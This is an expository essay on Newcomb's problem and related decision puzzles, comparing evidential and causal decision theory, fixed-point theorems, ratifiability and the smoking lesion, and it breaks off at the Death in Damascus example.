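# Newcomb-like and anthropic decision problems, and whether a rational choice must be a fixed point

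## Decision problems in which the choice is predicted, and what a fixed point is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. In ordinary examples, the state of the world does not depend on the choice. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can first settle how likely rain is, because the decision has no bearing on the weather. In a *Newcomb-like problem*, some state of the world does depend on the agent's choice, or on its general policy for choosing, but not as an effect of the act. Usually this is because somebody has predicted the choice, or because a copy of the agent, or a person who thinks very much like it, is choosing somewhere else.

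The agent's expectations about the world should then depend on what it expects itself to do, and its choice should depend on those expectations. In many theories, the solution is a fixed point, meaning a choice or belief that stays the same after the agent works through both dependencies once. In others, it is the policy that would have given the best results from the start, whether or not that policy is a fixed point.

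### Acts, states and independence

An *act* is something the agent can do, and a *state* is a way the rest of the world may be. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent's *credence* in a state is its degree of belief in that state, between 0 and 1. Its *utility* for an outcome is a number that is higher the more it wants that outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that gives an act, or a probability for each act, in every situation the agent may face. With one situation and two acts, a single number specifies the policy, namely the probability of one of the acts.

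Choosing which states to use is harder than it looks. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who divides the future into "I will pass the exam" and "I will fail it", notices that in either case she has more fun if she does not study, and decides not to study. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. Not studying is better in each state, so it *dominates* studying. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. With those probabilities, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.

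The student's reasoning fails because her states are not independent of her acts. Independence can be probabilistic, meaning that learning of the act would not change one's credence in the state, or causal, meaning that the act has no influence on the state. The student's states are independent of her acts in neither sense, so the distinction does not matter in her case, but in Newcomb's problem the right choice depends on which kind of independence the reasoning requires.

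### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that Nozick returned to it in 1974 and in a 1993 book. In its usual form, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*), and keeps what it takes. Before the agent began to deliberate, a predictor examined it and predicted its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the prediction was. The contents can no longer change, there is no backward causation, and the agent cares only about the money.

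| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Write P(s | a) for the credence in state s given act a, and u(a, s) for the utility of doing a in s. The quantity to maximise is

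V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s), summed over the states s.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever act the agent performs, and count one dollar as one unit of utility. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works the formula through:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value when R is above 0.5005. At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. For a large prize M and a small prize K, the threshold is ½ + K/(2M), so even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, an accuracy above 0.55 would be enough. The problem therefore arises even when the predictor is only a little better than a coin toss. Nozick, however, presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and thought it crucial that the predictor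 be almost certain to be right. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about what people would do at 0.6, and notes that much of the later literature uses a figure of 90%.

R must be the predictor's accuracy *given the act*, and it must be the same for both acts. A good overall record doesn't guarantee this. If 99 people out of 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always says "both boxes" is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so one-boxing earns nothing. R must also be the agent's own credence, given everything the agent knows about itself. Neal therefore stipulates that nothing the agent knows, including how its deliberation has gone so far, gives it reason to think the predictor is better or worse at predicting its choice than other agents' choices.

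*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, and to hold fixed its credences about whatever the act cannot cause. The philosopher David Lewis put this into a formula in 1981. Let each K be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it now does. Then

U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K), summed over the hypotheses K.

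The credence P(K) is not conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses K are that the box is full and that it is empty. If q is the agent's credence that the box is full, then U(one box) = 1,000,000q and U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000. The value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

There are other ways to write CDT. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do a, then s would obtain", and Brian Skyrms separated the factors an agent can influence from those it cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) uses the notation of statistics, which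 perhaps makes the contrast between EDT and CDT plainest. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a, while CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility there would be if an outside intervention set the act to a. The two can differ whenever something influences both the act and the outcome, as the agent's state of mind at the time of the examination influences both its choice and the contents of the box.

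Many readers who wrote in to Scientific American (1974) thought the two-boxer's dominance argument could be rejected along with the student's, because it assumes that the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and whether the million is in the box is not. They were right about the dependence, but the table can be redrawn with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which have the same probabilities whichever act the agent performs. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates, and the plain weighted average gives EDT's answer. However, the new states are not *causally* independent of the act. If the box is full, the agent makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking two. Each theory therefore has a table that meets its own test of independence and fails the other's. Redrawing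 the table does not settle which test matters, and Sjölander reports that decades of debate have brought no consensus.

### Twins, and agents who do not know where they are

Newcomb-like problems can arise without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two separated prisoners each choose whether to confess or stay silent. In the textbook's version, a prisoner who confesses gets five years if the other confesses too and goes free if the other is silent; a prisoner who stays silent gets eight years if the other confesses and one year if not. Confessing therefore shortens her sentence by three years if the other confesses and by one if the other is silent. Now suppose the prisoners are psychological twins, each of whom knows that the other thinks the same way and is 80% confident that the other will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years conditional on confessing and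 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years conditional on silence. An agent who follows EDT stays silent, as she would at any confidence above two thirds. An agent who follows CDT confesses, because her choice cannot affect her twin's. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and Lewis (1979) pointed out that each twin faces a Newcomb problem in which the other twin's act plays the role of the box's contents.

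In a *self-locating* problem, the agent may know everything about what the world contains and still not know who, where or when it is in that world. Sleeping Beauty, for example, wakes without knowing whether this is her first awakening or her second. Such problems belong with Newcomb's because the agent follows the same policy on all the occasions it cannot tell apart, so its choice on one is evidence about its choices on the others.

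### Fixed points

A *fixed point* of a function f is an input x that the function returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Suppose a nervous speaker's worry about stumbling makes her more likely to stumble. If her credence that she will stumble is x, the actual chance is f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. With a credence of 0.9 she overestimates the chance, which is 0.65, and with a credence of 0 she underestimates it, since it is still 0.2. Only a credence of 0.4 equals the chance that results from holding it, so 0.4 is the fixed point of f.

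Not every function has a fixed point, but by L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set in ordinary n-dimensional space to itself must have at least one. *Continuous* means that the function makes no jumps. A set is *closed* if it includes its edge, *bounded* if it does not extend to infinity, and *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In one dimension, the theorem can be proved with a graph. A continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal y = x at 0 and ends on or below it at 1, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(x) = x.

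The result can fail if one of its conditions is missing. The function x + 1 moves every number on the unbounded line. Halving moves every point of the interval from 0 to 1 with the endpoint 0 left out. A quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which is not convex because of its hole. The function that sends every number below ½ to 1 and every other number to 0 has no fixed point because its graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it at ½.

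If the agent may randomise, the set of policies is closed, bounded and convex, as Brouwer's theorem requires. With two acts, "one box" and "both boxes", each policy is a probability of one-boxing, and the policies fill the interval from 0 to 1. With three acts they fill a triangle, with four a tetrahedron, and so on. Without randomisation, the set would contain only a separate point for each act, so it would not be convex.

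Often, though, a problem has several best answers, and the function then has to return a set. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. If that player expects heads with a probability above ½, her best reply is heads, and if the probability is below ½, it is tails. At exactly ½, heads, tails and every mixture of them are equally good, so her best replies, given as probabilities of showing heads, are the whole interval [0, 1]. A fixed point of a set-valued function is an x that *belongs to* f(x). Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to this case in 1941. *The Worst-Case Weighted Multi-Objective Game with an Application to Supply Chain Competitions* applies his theorem to games in a form that again requires the underlying set to be closed, bounded and convex, and requires the function to give each point a nonempty, closed and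 convex set of answers. Instead of continuity, the theorem requires *upper semi-continuity*, which means that if a sequence of inputs approaches x, and answers to those inputs approach y, then y is among the answers to x.

In Matching Pennies, every mixture of heads and tails is a best reply to an opponent who plays heads with probability ½. Without these mixtures, the best reply would jump straight from tails to heads and there would be no fixed point. With them, the fixed point is for both players to flip their coins. Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. *Competitive Pricing Using Model-Based Bandits*, a paper on agents who quote prices against one another, defines it as a point where each agent's strategy is in its set of best responses to what the others do.

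Both theorems establish only that at least one fixed point exists, not where it is or how many there are. For example, the function f(x) = x satisfies Brouwer's conditions, and every point of its domain is fixed.

### Three standards for a choice

Let F(x, y) be the expected utility of acting on policy y in a world that has responded to policy x. "The world" here means whatever tracks the agent (a predictor, a twin, a copy), and the *dependence function* is the rule by which it responds to the policy. This notation distinguishes three notions that discussions of these problems tend to conflate.

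A belief p is *self-consistent* if it equals the probabilities that would hold if the agent believed p. Writing those probabilities as b(p), the condition is b(p) = p. The nervous speaker's belief of 0.4 is self-consistent. The definition doesn't involve utility, so holding a self-consistent belief may leave the agent badly off.

A *ratifiable choice* is a choice, possibly randomised, that is still best by causal expected utility once the agent is sure of making it. A policy p is ratifiable if, among all policies y, p itself makes F(p, y) as large as possible. Only the second argument of F varies, because the agent takes the world's response to p as given. A ratifiable choice is a best reply to itself, and so a fixed point of the best-reply function in Kakutani's sense. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea into *evidential* decision theory, hoping to reach the causal theorists' verdicts without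 referring to causes. The causal version used here follows Paul Weirich (1985) and Harper (1986). If the world's response varies continuously with the policy, Kakutani's theorem ensures that at least one ratifiable policy exists, though it may have to be randomised. In Death in Damascus, for example, a traveller knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in, and choosing either city with certainty is not ratifiable.

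An *ex ante optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected utility judged before the problem begins, counting everything that depends on the policy. It is the p that maximizes F(p, p). Both arguments vary together because a different policy would have drawn a different response. The definition does not require p to be a fixed point.

The first two notions require that an agent can have credences about its own acts while it is still deliberating, and Isaac Levi denied that it can. On his view, deliberation crowds out prediction, and Newcomb's problem rests on a mistaken assignment of probabilities to one's own acts. James Joyce answered that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including its own acts. The usual way of measuring such probabilities, by the bets a person will accept, fails because a bet on one's own act can change how likely the act is, much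 as a thermometer can warm the liquid it is measuring. Joyce's answer seems right, since the difficulty of measuring these credences is a poor reason to deny that they exist. But it leaves open whether a free agent should let them *guide* it, a question that theories of ratifiability and of self-consistent belief have to answer.

### Newcomb's problem by each standard

Running the three tests on Newcomb's problem requires deciding how the predictor treats an agent who randomises. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for any such agent. Neal finds this as unmotivated as a rule against reasoning with logarithms, but he also shows why the standard problem leaves the predictor's response unspecified. Suppose half of all agents one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It is right 80% of the time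 if it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. But an agent who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the prediction was one-boxing. For that agent, the predictor is certainly right if the agent one-boxes and certainly wrong otherwise, so a single accuracy R no longer describes the situation.

Neal mentions a neater rule, due to Scott Aaronson (2013): if the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p. A predictor of this kind tracks the policy and not the outcome of the coin. It matches the act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is certainty at either end and sinks to ½ in the middle. The expected utility of acting on y when the predictor has responded to x is then

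F(x, y) = 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − y).

Suppose an agent has credence p that it will one-box and the same credence p that the box is full, and it chooses by setting a random device to p. It then one-boxes with probability p, and the box is full with probability p, as it believed. So b(p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, and every one of these beliefs is self-consistent. Self-consistency does rule out some combinations of beliefs, such as being sure of one-boxing while 70% confident that the box is empty. But it gives the agent no reason to prefer p = 1, which yields a million dollars, to p = 0, which yields a thousand.

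A policy is ratifiable if it is a best reply to itself. If the agent is sure that its policy is p, its credence in a full box is p, and the value of switching to some other policy y is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − y). Switching doesn't change the first term, and the second is largest at y = 0, whatever p is. Taking both boxes for certain is therefore the best reply to every policy, so the only ratifiable policy is p = 0.

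The proof in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* applies Brouwer's theorem to a continuous function whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria of a game. Such a function usually adds to each act's probability the amount by which that act beats the current policy, if it does, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability of one-boxing and measure utility in thousands of dollars. Two-boxing then beats the current policy by p and one-boxing never beats it, so the function sends p to p/(1 + p). An agent that starts out certain to one-box and revises its policy this way moves to a probability of ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on towards zero, which is the function's only fixed point.

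The ex ante value of policy p is F(p, p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p. This increases with p, so it is highest at p = 1.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Chance of a full box if the agent acts on p | Causal gain from switching to two-boxing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| ½ | ½ | $500 | $500,500 |
| 1 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second and third standards disagree completely because they count different effects of p. Each extra unit of p costs $1,000 through the act and brings $1,000,000 through the prediction. Ex ante evaluation counts both effects, while ratifiability counts only the first, since the agent can no longer change the prediction by the time of the choice.

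The ratifiable answer does not depend on how the predictor treats people who randomise. Under any rule, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, since the box's contents are already settled. The ex ante answer depends on the rule. Under Nozick's, p = 1 is still best. But if the predictor fills the box for anyone whose probability of one-boxing is at least ½, the best policy is p = ½, which guarantees the million and adds $1,000 half the time, for an expected $1,000,500. If the probability must be more than ½, any p above ½ can be improved by moving it closer to ½, so there is no best policy, and a maximum, like a fixed point, is guaranteed to exist only under certain conditions.

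Causal theorists can accept all of these sums. Someone who knows the problem is coming, and whom the predictor has not yet examined, can cause the box to be filled by becoming the kind of person who one-boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two camps, which holds that it is rational to cultivate that disposition but not to one-box when the time comes. The camps still disagree about what an agent already facing the boxes should do, and whether the value of the best policy gives it any reason to follow that policy.

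A two-boxer can say that a rational choice must be a fixed point, citing ratifiability. A one-boxer may answer that this requirement is misplaced and that a policy needs only to be the best one. Or she may accept the requirement but apply it to beliefs. Every value of p, including p = 1, is then a fixed point, and she uses utility to choose among them, as fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) does.

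Whether a rational choice must be a fixed point is unclear until we specify the function, because every policy is a fixed point of some function, such as the one that returns that policy for every input. Even b depends on how the agent gets from belief to act. For the agent with the random device, b(p) is p, so every belief is a fixed point. For an agent that always does what CDT prescribes, b(p) is 0 for every p, so only the two-boxer's belief is self-consistent, and the ex ante optimal policy is a fixed point of neither b nor the best-reply function. Two questions therefore remain for the harder cases: whether rationality requires a fixed point at all, and which function, if any, would justify the requirement.

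## One box or two: the arguments, and whether the predictor's method matters

Philosophers are divided over Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 poll of the profession, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered favoured taking both boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down the same poll by specialism and shows that decision theorists favoured two boxes by a wider margin, 73% to 21%, though only 48 of them answered.

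### The two arguments

The case for taking both boxes is an argument from dominance:

1. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that.
2. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If one act pays more than another in every state, and the agent cannot influence which state obtains, the agent should prefer the act that pays more.
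4. So the agent should take both boxes.

The case for taking one box compares expected values:

1. The probability that the opaque box is full is R given that the agent takes only that box, and 1 − R given that the agent takes both.
2. R is above 0.5005.
3. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act.
4. So the agent should take only the opaque box.

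Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts one conclusion must reject a premise of the other. Evidentialists (supporters of EDT) reject the dominance principle as stated, because the states here are not probabilistically independent of the acts. Causalists (supporters of CDT) reject the third premise of the expected-value argument, because they think the weights should reflect only what the act can bring about. Functional decision theory (FDT) supports one-boxing for a different reason. It treats the agent as setting the output of a function that the predictor also computes.

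People without training in philosophy may instead be rejecting the premise that the choice cannot affect the box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects older polls in which most people chose one box: 74% of the 652 readers who wrote to Scientific American, 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment, and 65% of the 40 participants in a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. The researchers' own first study also found a majority for one box, but their second, which did more to rule out backwards causation, found a majority for two. They suggest that people move towards two-boxing as they stop thinking that the choice might affect the earlier prediction. If so, some of the popular support for one-boxing comes from misreading the problem and is not evidence for EDT.

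### Why one-boxers end up richer

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face the boxes.

| | Found a full box | Found an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $0 each | $900,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 100 people, $1,001,000 each | 900 people, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

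The causalist replies that one-boxers are richer on average only because the predictor filled the opaque box more often for them. Among people whose opaque box was full, two-boxers left with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people whose opaque box was empty. Every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 and knew it at the time. Nozick made the point by imagining a friend who stands behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows the friend would advise taking both boxes whatever the opaque one contains.

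A one-boxer can answer that the predictor offered her a full box because she is a one-boxer. Joyce accepts this and grants that it would have been better for him to be the one-boxing type, but he denies that this gives him a reason to take one box now. He separates an act's *auspiciousness* (how good the news of it would be) from its *efficacy* (how much good it would do), and holds that only efficacy should settle a choice. Ordinary two-boxers do not seem to reason this way. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* tested whether people who chose two boxes would still prefer to learn that they had chosen one, and found that they did not draw the distinction. Joyce's distinction may still be a good defence of two-boxing, but it does not explain why most two-boxers choose as they do.

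The evidentialist compares the rows of the table, while the causalist compares the people within each column. The winnings therefore cannot settle who is right without an argument about which comparison counts.

### The smoking lesion

The standard case against EDT replaces the predictor with a disease. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking does not cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −100, and that 60% of smokers but only 10% of abstainers get cancer. Then V(smoke) = 1 − 60 = −59 and V(abstain) = −10, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining. But abstaining would deprive Susan of a pleasure without protecting her from cancer. Almost everybody agrees that she should smoke, as CDT recommends.

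Most evidentialists agree too, and argue that EDT does not really advise her to abstain. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to. If Susan notices this desire (the "tickle" in the *tickle defence*), she already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would give her: P(cancer | smoke, desire) = P(cancer | abstain, desire). Given the desire, smoking is no longer correlated with cancer, so EDT also recommends it.

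Sjölander makes a similar point using *structural equations*, which give each variable as a function of its causes. In his model, the act of someone who follows EDT or CDT depends only on her decision theory and her beliefs. If the lesion affects neither, it cannot affect her act. The correlation in the population must then come from people who follow some other rule, and she can learn nothing about herself from it.

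The tickle defence requires the lesion to act through something the agent can notice before she decides. Neal describes a version of the case in which it does not. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to reason as causalists do, and so smoke, while people without it tend to reason as evidentialists do, and so abstain. Ahmed thinks this is absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking would also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them the two rules give the same advice. Neal stipulates in reply that everyone has heard of it. Ellery Eells, another defender of EDT, objected that rational people all use the correct rule, so the lesion could not affect which rule they use. Neal points out that careful people trying to be rational have disagreed about the rule for decades.

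His answers seem enough to make the case coherent, if far-fetched. An evidentialist then has to say either that one should abstain in this version, even though the lesion is still beyond one's control, or that some other feature of EDT avoids that advice. Newcomb's problem is closer to this version than to the original, because everyone who faces the boxes wants the money and knows the setup, and one-boxers and two-boxers differ in how they reason.

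### Can the problem arise?

Some philosophers refuse to take sides because they doubt that anyone could face the problem. J. L. Mackie (1977) held that no conceivable situation meets all its conditions at once. Ahmed (2014) called it science fiction that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez (2018) examined several supposed real-life examples, found that none qualified, and challenged his opponents to describe one in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the required probabilities.

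Others doubt that the agent would have a choice. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what the agent should do if her existing character already determines what she will do, though he softened this for predictors that sometimes err. John Pollock (2010) suggested that whatever property the predictor relies on might force the agent to choose as she does. Neal replies that if the property makes the choice involuntary, it does so whether or not anyone uses it to predict the choice. He also notes that people do reconsider and reverse their views, and he requires no more freedom than that.

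To meet Bermúdez's challenge, Neal first lists thirteen conditions for a valid Newcomb problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, and examining participants does not interfere with their thinking. Participants have ample time to deliberate after the predictor fills the boxes. They have good evidence for what they believe about the setup, take part only once, and care only about their own winnings. The population includes people who will choose each option and people who think carefully. Its members cannot all be perfectly rational, since they would then all choose alike and the predictor would need no skill. R must also be the same for both acts and hold given everything the participant knows, though Neal allows small differences between the two values.

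### A predictor with ordinary statistics

Neal's predictor sorts people into groups by such things as birthplace, height, education and brain volume. Let wᵢ be the share of the population in group i, qᵢ the share of that group who would take one box, and pᵢ the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member of the group. Its accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers is then

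R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

The predictor has to choose the pᵢ so that R₁ = R₂. Suppose 80% of people are in a group where 5% would one-box, and 20% are in a group where 55% would. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each group, it is right for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates by always forecasting one-boxing for the smaller group and forecasting it with probability 0.139 for the larger. Both rates are then 77%, the highest equal accuracy possible with these groups.

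For other invented populations, Neal gets maximum accuracies of 0.71 and 0.94. Evidence from real people is scarce. Shafir and Tversky told their participants that a computer program had predicted their choices, though no such program existed. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have been right for about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because they chose and scored the rule on the same 40 people. But the problem needs an accuracy only just above one half, which ordinary statistical methods should be able to reach.

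To estimate the qᵢ, the predictor needs to watch people who believe they face the real problem, so it has to lie to its first participants about its record. Their choices may depend on the accuracy it claims. If it claims 0.7 and their behaviour allows only 0.65, it has to try a lower figure on a new sample. The accuracy it finally announces must be a fixed point, a figure it can achieve given how people behave after hearing it. Neal admits that 0.5 could be the only such figure, but sees little reason to expect this.

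Whether the correlation holds from the participant's own point of view depends on what she knows. If she knows her group and the predictor's forecasting probabilities, she knows the chance that her box is full, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. If she doesn't know her group, her choice is evidence about it. In the example above, taking one box raises her credence that she is in the smaller group from 0.2 to 0.733. That group always gets a full box and the larger group gets one with probability 0.139, so her credence that the box is full is 0.77, which equals R. If she takes both boxes, her credence that the box is empty is also 0.77.

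A participant's private knowledge is a more serious problem. In one of Neal's models with R = 0.7, a participant who knows she has a trait that only one person in five shares should put the predictor's accuracy in her own case at only 0.56. His conditions hold exactly only when her beliefs about the groups are suitably symmetrical, and he concedes that whether they would hold for real people is an empirical question. However, the theories conflict under weaker conditions than his. EDT favours one box whenever taking it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. Even in the most lopsided of his two-group examples, the probability is 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing, a difference of 0.056. Neal's case is not far-fetched, though staging it would be expensive and dishonest, so he has given Bermúdez most of what he asked for.

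### The same prediction for everyone

Neal thinks the right answer becomes clearer in an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for the whole population. If most people would take one box, it fills everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants learn only that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, say 80% or 20%. A participant who thinks these equally likely, and who considers herself typical, should update on her own choice. If she takes one box, her credence that one-boxers are the majority is

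0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

Her choice is therefore as strong evidence that the box is full as it is in the standard problem, and EDT again recommends taking only one box. If people's behaviour varies continuously with the R they hear about, a suitable share of one-boxers exists, by the same argument that shows a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

In this version, everybody finds the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both boxes always end up $1,000 richer than those who take one. A one-boxer can no longer argue that she wins more than her two-boxing neighbours, though she can still say that populations of one-boxers are richer than populations of two-boxers. But her choice doesn't change which kind of population she is in, because the predictor has already taken its sample. Anyone who one-boxes in the standard problem because one-boxers get rich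 should therefore take both boxes here, but those who do so because of EDT should still take only one, and have to defend EDT without appealing to the winnings.

Neal applies this reasoning to the standard problem. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. Some of these differences influence how people choose, and the predictor uses some of those. Neal thinks a participant who knew exactly which causes connected her choice to the prediction would clearly see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the causes are, he concludes that she should take both even if she doesn't know them. He suspects that people miss this because real causes, unlike a lesion that is either present or absent, are too numerous and obscure to picture.

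Pollock tested the same step with a case in which a gene influences how people choose, the predictor goes by the gene, and the participant unexpectedly gets a chance to learn her variant for $500. Pollock and Neal think she would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so she should take both now and save the $500. EDT can instead recommend buying the test and then taking both boxes. Suppose R is 0.9 and she is sure that she would take one box without the test. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.9. If buying the test is not itself evidence about the box, buying it and taking both is worth $900,000 + $1,000 − $500 = $900,500 to her, against $900,000 for taking one box untested.

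Ahmed replies that before the test her choice is a symptom of what is in the box, but after the test it no longer is. She faces two different problems, and insisting that they have the same answer begs the question. This refutes the charge of inconsistency. It also shows that Neal's inference is another form of the dominance principle, which evidentialists rejected at the start. Neal's examples make that principle more attractive, and the impersonal version removes the most popular reason for doubting it, but they do not prove it.

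### From a good predictor to a near-perfect one

The intuition is harder to sustain as accuracy rises. In the two-group example, 45% of the smaller group take both boxes, and all of them leave with $1,001,000. The predictor treats them exactly as it treats the one-boxers in their group, so it is easy to believe that those one-boxers could have done the same. But within a group the predictor can do no better than forecast the majority choice, so its accuracy cannot exceed the majority's average share of a group. For an accuracy of 0.9999, on average no more than one person in 10,000 could choose differently from her group's majority, so almost no one would win $1,001,000 and suggest by example that a one-boxer could have done better.

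Neal doubts that any list of attributes could achieve such accuracy, since a choice may depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. He concludes that the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, and in that case he favours taking one box, because the participant might be the simulation. His answer therefore depends on the predictor's method. For anyone who thinks a simulation would not be conscious, he recommends treating it like prediction by groups and taking both boxes. This is consistent, because no premise of the dominance argument involves R. But the example of the Norwegians and Italians adds little support for two-boxing here, so a reader who was persuaded by it has to rely on the dominance principle alone.

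Sjölander gives a different reason why the method matters. He complains that writers declare EDT or CDT the winner in Newcomb's problem without saying what winning means, and he proposes a measure: the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given decision theory. His equations let the prediction depend on background facts such as age and education, and also on the agent's decision theory. The act has no effect on the prediction. If x is the small prize and z the large one, the average utility under theory d is

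E(U(d)) = x · P(agents take both boxes under d) + z · (1 − P(the predictor forecasts two-boxing under d)).

Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor uses only birthplace and height, and has already compiled its statistics, Δ is 0 and CDT leaves everyone $1,000 better off. If it can detect how people reason, Δ may be close to 1, and EDT does better by nearly $999,000. The predictor's past accuracy does not show which case applies, because a predictor that relies on background facts may have been right very often, yet its forecasts would stay the same if everyone changed their decision theory.

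If everyone adopted CDT, even the statistical predictor would find only two-boxers when it drew a fresh sample, and it would leave every box empty. A policy-maker who expected this should promote one-boxing even by CDT's standards, just as someone the predictor has not yet examined should become a one-boxer. Sjölander's measure is therefore a way to decide which decision theory to teach, and a causalist can accept his answer while still taking both boxes.

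## Unstable decisions and the demand that a choice be ratifiable

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist does not need to predict her own choice, because two-boxing is better in every state. When no act is best in every state, CDT's ranking depends on the agent's credences in the states. If somebody has predicted her choice, those credences depend on what she expects herself to do, so the act with the highest causal expected utility may stop being the best once she decides on it.

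Many causalists respond by requiring a rational choice to be a fixed point. Some require the choice to be ratifiable, and others require the agent to deliberate until her credences stop changing. The cases below test whether being a fixed point is necessary for a choice to be rational, and whether it is sufficient.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Death in Damascus*, a page of notes on the problem, traces the story to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, though the story is probably much older.

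To make this a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which somebody compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he will be in. He knows this, so he would see being in either city as strong evidence that his appointment is there.

Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the journey to Aleppo costs him 100. If x is his credence that Death will be in Aleppo, then

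U(Aleppo) = 1,000(1 − x) − 100 = 900 − 1,000x

U(Damascus) = 1,000x.

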